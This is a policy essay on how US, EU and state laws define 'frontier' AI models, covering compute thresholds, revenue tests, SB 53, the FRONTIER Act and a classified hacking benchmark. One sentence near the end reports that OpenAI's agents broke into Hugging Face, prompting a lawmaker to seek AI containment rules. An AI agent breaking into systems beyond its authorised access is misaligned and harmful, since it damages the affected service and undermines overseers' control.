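"Frontier model" has been easier to define than "agent", because drafters can count the operations used to train a model. Most American definitions set the threshold at 10^26 operations. But "frontier" describes how a model compares with others, so the models it refers to keep changing, while the number in a statute stays the same until legislators amend it.

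### Two meanings from the start

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Anderljung and many colleagues, including employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, used "frontier AI" for highly capable models that might threaten public safety. It gave 10^26 operations as an example of a possible threshold. Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which defined frontier models relative to existing models rather than by danger, as large models more capable than the most advanced existing ones. Read literally, this definition would exclude a model once it was released, because it would then be an existing model itself. For its AI Safety Summit that November, the British government instead included models that "match or exceed" the most advanced existing ones. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*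 (2026), an article from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, still uses that wording and calls the term "a moving relative benchmark".

In 2023 both meanings picked out roughly the same few models, but over time they pick out different ones. A model that can help an amateur make a dangerous virus does not become safer when a better model comes out, even though it is no longer at the frontier. A law meant to help the government learn about abilities nobody has seen before should follow the newest models, while a law meant to control a known danger needs a test for that danger that applies to models of any age.

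Several official terms overlap with "frontier model":

| Term | Source | What makes a model fit |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | Stanford researchers, 2021, and now several US laws and bills | Broad training data and many possible uses; it need not be advanced |
| Dual-use foundation model | US executive order, 2023 | Broad data, tens of billions of parameters, and strong performance at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health |
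| General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | EU AI Act | Capabilities on a par with the most advanced models, or an equivalent impact |
| Frontier model | California's SB 53 and the laws and bills modelled on it | A foundation model above 10^26 operations |

In a 2024 article, Gina Helfrich of the University of Edinburgh argued that people should reject the term "frontier AI", partly because the frontier of the American West was land that settlers took from its inhabitants. She also objected that the term serves the companies that promote it and draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. One reply is that economists and engineers have long used "frontier" to mean the limit of what is currently possible, with no reference to settlers. The experiments on "beast" and "virus" also suggest that a single metaphor changes few minds. Helfrich's point about attention is more relevant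 to a law's scope, because a statute on frontier models doesn't cover an old image generator that makes fake nudes, which leaves a gap unless another law covers that harm.

### How a temporary number became the standard

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 contained two definitions. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), compares them with later ones. The main definition, of a "dual-use foundation model", depended on what a model could do, such as help non-experts make biological weapons. A model with such capabilities was covered even if it had safeguards against misuse.

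Companies would have struggled to apply that definition to a model they had not yet built. The order therefore directed the Department of Commerce to write technical conditions for its reporting rules. Until Commerce did so, the rules would apply to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce had finished its rule. By then California's legislature had already used the 10^26 figure, so the temporary threshold became the usual one in the United States.

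The California bill, SB 1047, would have required safety precautions from developers of "covered models". The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model with enough training compute to perform about as well as a 10^26 model would have in 2024. The second criterion was meant to keep the law useful as training became more efficient, but it would have been hard to apply. Few if any developers had used that much compute by 2024, so a company would have had to compare its model with a largely hypothetical one.

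The final version dropped the performance test and required a training cost of more than $100 million on top of the 10^26 operations. LawAI's paper points out that this reversed the effect, because the performance test would have added efficient models to the law's scope, while the cost test would gradually have removed cheap ones. For example, a developer renting chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second needs about 69 million chip-hours to reach 10^26 operations. The law would cover the model if each chip rented for $2 an hour, since training would cost $139 million, but not at $1 an hour, when it would cost $69 million.

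Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), he warned that "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". A year later he signed SB 53, which excludes specialised models because it covers only foundation models. A model trained only on DNA is therefore outside the law at any size, although the 2023 placeholder would have covered it above 10^23 operations.

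SB 53 imposes lighter duties than SB 1047. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Other developers above the compute threshold only have to publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report serious safety incidents. According to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators added a $100 million revenue floor to spare start-ups. They later raised it to $500 million, one of several changes meant to satisfy opponents.

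New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with different tests from California's, including one for distilled models, which developers train to imitate a larger model. Amendments in March 2026 brought the act's definitions largely into line with California's. The engrossed text of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, copies California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word. The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), does the same, but it sorts developers by spending as well as revenue.

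| Law or bill | Models | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order placeholder, 2023 | Over 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | No condition |
| SB 1047, May 2024 | Over 10^26, or likely to match a 10^26 model of 2024 | No condition |
| SB 1047, final | Over 10^26, or a covered model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 | Training cost over $100 million, or $10 million for the fine-tuning |
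| SB 53, 2025 | Foundation models over 10^26 | Yearly revenue over $500 million for the main duties |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Over 10^26, or distilled from such a model | Training cost over $100 million, or $5 million if distilled |
| RAISE Act, March 2026 | Largely as in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
| SB 315 (Illinois), engrossed text | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | As in SB 53 | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI; $5 billion and $10 billion for the strictest duties |

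The posted text of the FRONTIER Act gives the threshold as ten times 26, or 260, operations. This is almost certainly a typesetting error for 10^26, and a court would probably correct it, but read literally, the threshold would cover every foundation model ever made.

### Estimating a model's training compute

A model consists largely of parameters, numbers that training adjusts. It learns from text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly twice as much arithmetic again. That gives six operations per parameter per token:

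training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. This is above the 10^25 at which the EU presumes systemic risk, but only about a third of the American threshold. Training a distilled model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds.

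These numbers are totals for the whole of training, so a developer that trains on half as many chips for twice as long uses the same total. The California committee's analysis describes 10^26 as a number of operations per second, a common mistake that would make the threshold a measure of computer speed.

For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the formula counts only the parameters in use. DeepSeek's R1 is built on a model that has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them on each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for that training, a thirtieth of the Californian threshold, and the later training that turned the model into R1 added little. Yet the committee's analysis of SB 53 lists R1 among its four examples of modern frontier models. Another is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic told the business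 professor Ethan Mollick in 2025 was also below 10^26. At least two of the four examples therefore did not meet the bill's definition of a frontier model.

### Training after the first training run

Developers now do much of their work after the first long training run. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model attempts many problems and the developer rewards good answers. SB 53 expressly counts the computation used for this, along with fine-tuning and "other material modifications". If the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model used another 7 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.06 × 10^26 and the model would become a frontier model. The 2023 placeholder did not specify whether later training counted.

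The FRONTIER Act replaces "material" with "substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed, such as adding a feature. Such a change may involve no training. The definition also applies only to a model that is already a frontier model, but the calculation is supposed to determine whether the model is one.

Distillation raises the question of which computation to count. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generated all 10 trillion tokens used to train the 30-billion-parameter one. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 8 × 10^24 operations to the smaller model's 1.8 × 10^24. The AI Act's preamble counts the generation of synthetic training data, which would bring the total to 9.8 × 10^24, just short of the EU's threshold. The American definitions based on SB 53 do not mention synthetic data.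 New York's 2025 text tried to address distillation directly, but it would not have covered this model, because the larger model's training used fewer than 10^26 operations and the smaller model's own training would have cost only about $2.5 million at the chip prices above.

A second gap can open when two companies train one model. If one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and another fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^25 more, the result is a frontier model under SB 53, because the law adds the two together. But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, and neither company did so alone. Arguably, the model then has no frontier developer, so nobody has duties for it under the law.

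None of these definitions counts the computation a model uses after release. A reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers, can often solve harder problems if it has more time. Writing 20,000 tokens of working for one answer takes the 30-billion-parameter model about 1.2 × 10^15 operations, so a billion such answers take two-thirds as much computation as its training did. There is a good reason to exclude this computation, because a developer cannot know before release how much customers will use a model. But two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in what they achieve for a customer who is willing to pay for longer working.

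### Too many models, or the wrong ones

A fixed threshold covers more models as computing gets cheaper. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI projected about 30 models trained with more than 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Most of those 200 would be far from the frontier. *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a guide to SB 53 by the law firm Orrick, calls this expansion "scope creep".

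The overreach would do less harm than those figures suggest, and much less than the same threshold would do in a licensing law. The revenue floor reserves the heavier duties for large firms, so a small company whose model passes 10^26 in 2030 will mostly have to publish facts it would probably put on its website anyway.

Dangerous models may also fall below the threshold. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, so even within one company, a more capable model may use less compute. LawAI's paper describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and warns that a chain of proxies can stop serving its purpose.

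A threshold set relative to other models' training compute would fix the overreach. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning considered a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. They forecast that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, while the number of models above any fixed threshold would keep rising. But companies often keep their training compute secret, so a developer might not know the size of the largest run. The rule would also stop covering older or more efficient models even faster than a fixed threshold does, regardless of their capabilities.

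### Why drafters keep the number

The case for compute thresholds is mainly practical. A developer can estimate how much compute a model will need before spending money on training, without running a test whose result experts might dispute. In comments on a California report, LawAI called compute "an excellent initial filter" and recommended combining it with capability evaluations, exemptions and different tiers of duties. Third Way, a centrist think tank, considers a technically correct definition less important than a policy that covers the most worrying capabilities without holding back development.

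Training compute is also a better legal test than a driving-automation level, because the level depends on what a carmaker intends, while an inspector could check the computing done on particular chips against the operator's records. A compute limit is also harder to design around than a drone weight limit, because less training usually makes a worse product. When 250 grams became the weight at which American hobbyists had to register their drones, DJI brought out a camera drone that weighed 249 grams.

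A more serious worry is that outsiders cannot tell which companies are rightly exempt, as with New York's hiring law. SB 53 does not require a company that estimates its model used 9 × 10^25 operations to tell anyone. If the company publishes no report, the public cannot tell whether its model falls below the threshold or the company miscalculated.

The numerical threshold works well as a first filter if missing a dangerous model does little harm, or if another test can catch that model. The EU has such a test, but SB 53 does not.

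### The EU's second test

The AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, which is close to what "frontier" means in ordinary speech. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has these capabilities. The provider can try to rebut that presumption, so the burden falls on the party that knows most about the model.

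The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold using criteria that include its number of parameters, training data, benchmark results and reach, such as having at least 10,000 registered business users. A panel of scientists can alert the Commission to such a model. This would give officials a way to deal with a model like R1, but someone has to notice it first, and the decision may come after its release.

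The relative test compares a model with the most advanced ones, so the bar rises each time a company releases a better model. A provider could argue that last year's model no longer has high-impact capabilities, even though the model itself has not changed. The Commission could reject that argument under the designation criteria, but the definition supports it.

### A classified test for hacking

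The federal government took another approach in June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), orders agencies to develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". It does not mention compute. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to selected partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

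A test of ability can catch an efficient model that a compute threshold would miss. Keeping the test and its threshold secret also has some advantages, because developers cannot tune a model to score just below a limit they do not know, and a published hacking test might teach people to hack. But the benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that was excellent at designing biological viruses and poor at breaking into computers would not reach the threshold.

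The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August and did not publish it. Sources in Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026) say it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". If the report is right, officials were required to set a measurable threshold but chose a definition as vague as the popular term. The definition excludes open models, which anyone can download. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist who said the framework was never the right tool for advanced open models from Chinese companies, such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

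The secrecy affects companies as well as the public. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know the thresholds or which models were included. In a second Axios *Scoop* (2026), from 9 September, a source described the government's definition as "you know what I mean". That falls well short of Holmes' idea of fair warning, although a voluntary scheme needs less warning than a criminal law, and developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, noted that the agency's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the text was still unpublished in September, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed which models the framework covers as one of the questions still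 open in mid-October.

Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, which argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and widened access only after the administration agreed. These events are good evidence that companies felt pressure, though the article accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The definition also did little to restrain the government, which acted against Anthropic under other powers before the framework existed.

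The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide who meets it. It proposes having federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI companies for money, check the evaluations. That would give someone outside the agencies a chance to find mistakes while keeping the benchmark secret.

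The table applies four of the tests to five models:

| Model | 2023 placeholder | EU AI Act | SB 53 | Order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion parameters, 3.6 × 10^25 operations | Outside | Presumed covered | Outside | Depends on its hacking ability |
| The same model after reinforcement learning, 1.06 × 10^26 | Unclear | Presumed covered | Covered | Depends on its hacking ability |
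| Distilled model, 1.8 × 10^24 | Outside | Outside unless the Commission designates it | Outside | Depends on its hacking ability |
| DNA model, 10^24 | Covered | Outside, if it is not general-purpose | Outside | Outside |
| Open model that is excellent at hacking, 5 × 10^25 | Outside | Presumed covered | Outside | Fits the order, but reportedly excluded by the framework |

### Regulating the company

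A 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues that rules should cover large frontier developers instead of particular models or uses. Its main reason is that nobody yet knows how serious the risks are, so regulation should first help the government and the public find out. A developer's security, internal experiments and unreleased models all affect those risks, and none of them belongs to a single product. A company also cannot escape such a rule by making its next model more efficient.

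In the United States, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act place duties only on developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A company that spent $10 billion on very efficient models, each trained below that threshold, would have no duties under either.

Revenue is easy to check and indicates whether a company can afford lawyers and auditors, but it is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sells nothing would avoid the heavier duties under SB 53. The FRONTIER Act adds a spending test, which is a better measure of danger, but its duties apply only to developers that meet both tests, so the same laboratory would again avoid them. The bill also counts the revenue of affiliates, which it defines as companies that control each other "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a parent that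 owns a laboratory directly. Illinois' text includes such a parent by using the phrase "directly or indirectly".

The greatest risk of regulating by company size is that a small firm could build a dangerous model, perhaps by modifying someone else's open one. A law could reduce that risk by basing duties such as audits and security plans on company size, but basing the rules for releasing a model on a test of its abilities, whoever made it.

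### Who may change the threshold

Earlier versions of SB 53 let the state's attorney general adjust its scope by regulation. Legislators removed that power and instead required the California Department of Technology to advise them, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department stopped taking public comments on 1 June 2026. The State of California's page for the recommendations, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no report in August.

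SB 53 directs the department to aim for a definition that applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". In most of the earlier examples, a popular word influenced the first version of a definition, but here the word also guides later changes. If the department follows the word "frontier" closely, it will recommend raising the compute threshold as training runs grow, even if models below the new threshold can still cause a catastrophe. The committee's analysis takes a broader view of the task. It says that a dangerous model may come to need less compute, and that the department can recommend tests based on capability.

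The department must also consider whether a developer can know in advance that it is covered, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute and revenue meet the first two criteria better than a capability test, which a developer can run only once it has a model to test.

The FRONTIER Act has a better target but a worse mechanism. An official in the Commerce Department would set the thresholds to cover only the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". But the bill says only that this official may "increase" them, and the review every two years is limited to whether an increase is warranted. If better methods made it possible to train a dangerous model with 3 × 10^25 operations, the official would have to take that into account but could not lower the threshold to cover the model.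 One argument for the restriction is that it stops an agency from extending the law to small companies without a vote in Congress. Letting the official lower the threshold, perhaps to no less than 10^25 operations, would keep most of that protection.

The FRONTIER Act's prospects are uncertain. In June, Roll Call reported on a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). OpenAI proposed writing the California, New York and Illinois rules into federal law and then overriding the states (Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, with Trahan among its sponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).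 *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models and hoped for a committee vote in September (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). As of 17 September, no AI bill approved in committee that summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

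Even if Congress leaves state laws in place, a federal definition could lead California to change its own. SB 53 requires the technology department to align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as that fits the state law's purposes. If the federal government adopted the 10^26 threshold and later raised it, the department would have to consider recommending the same increase.
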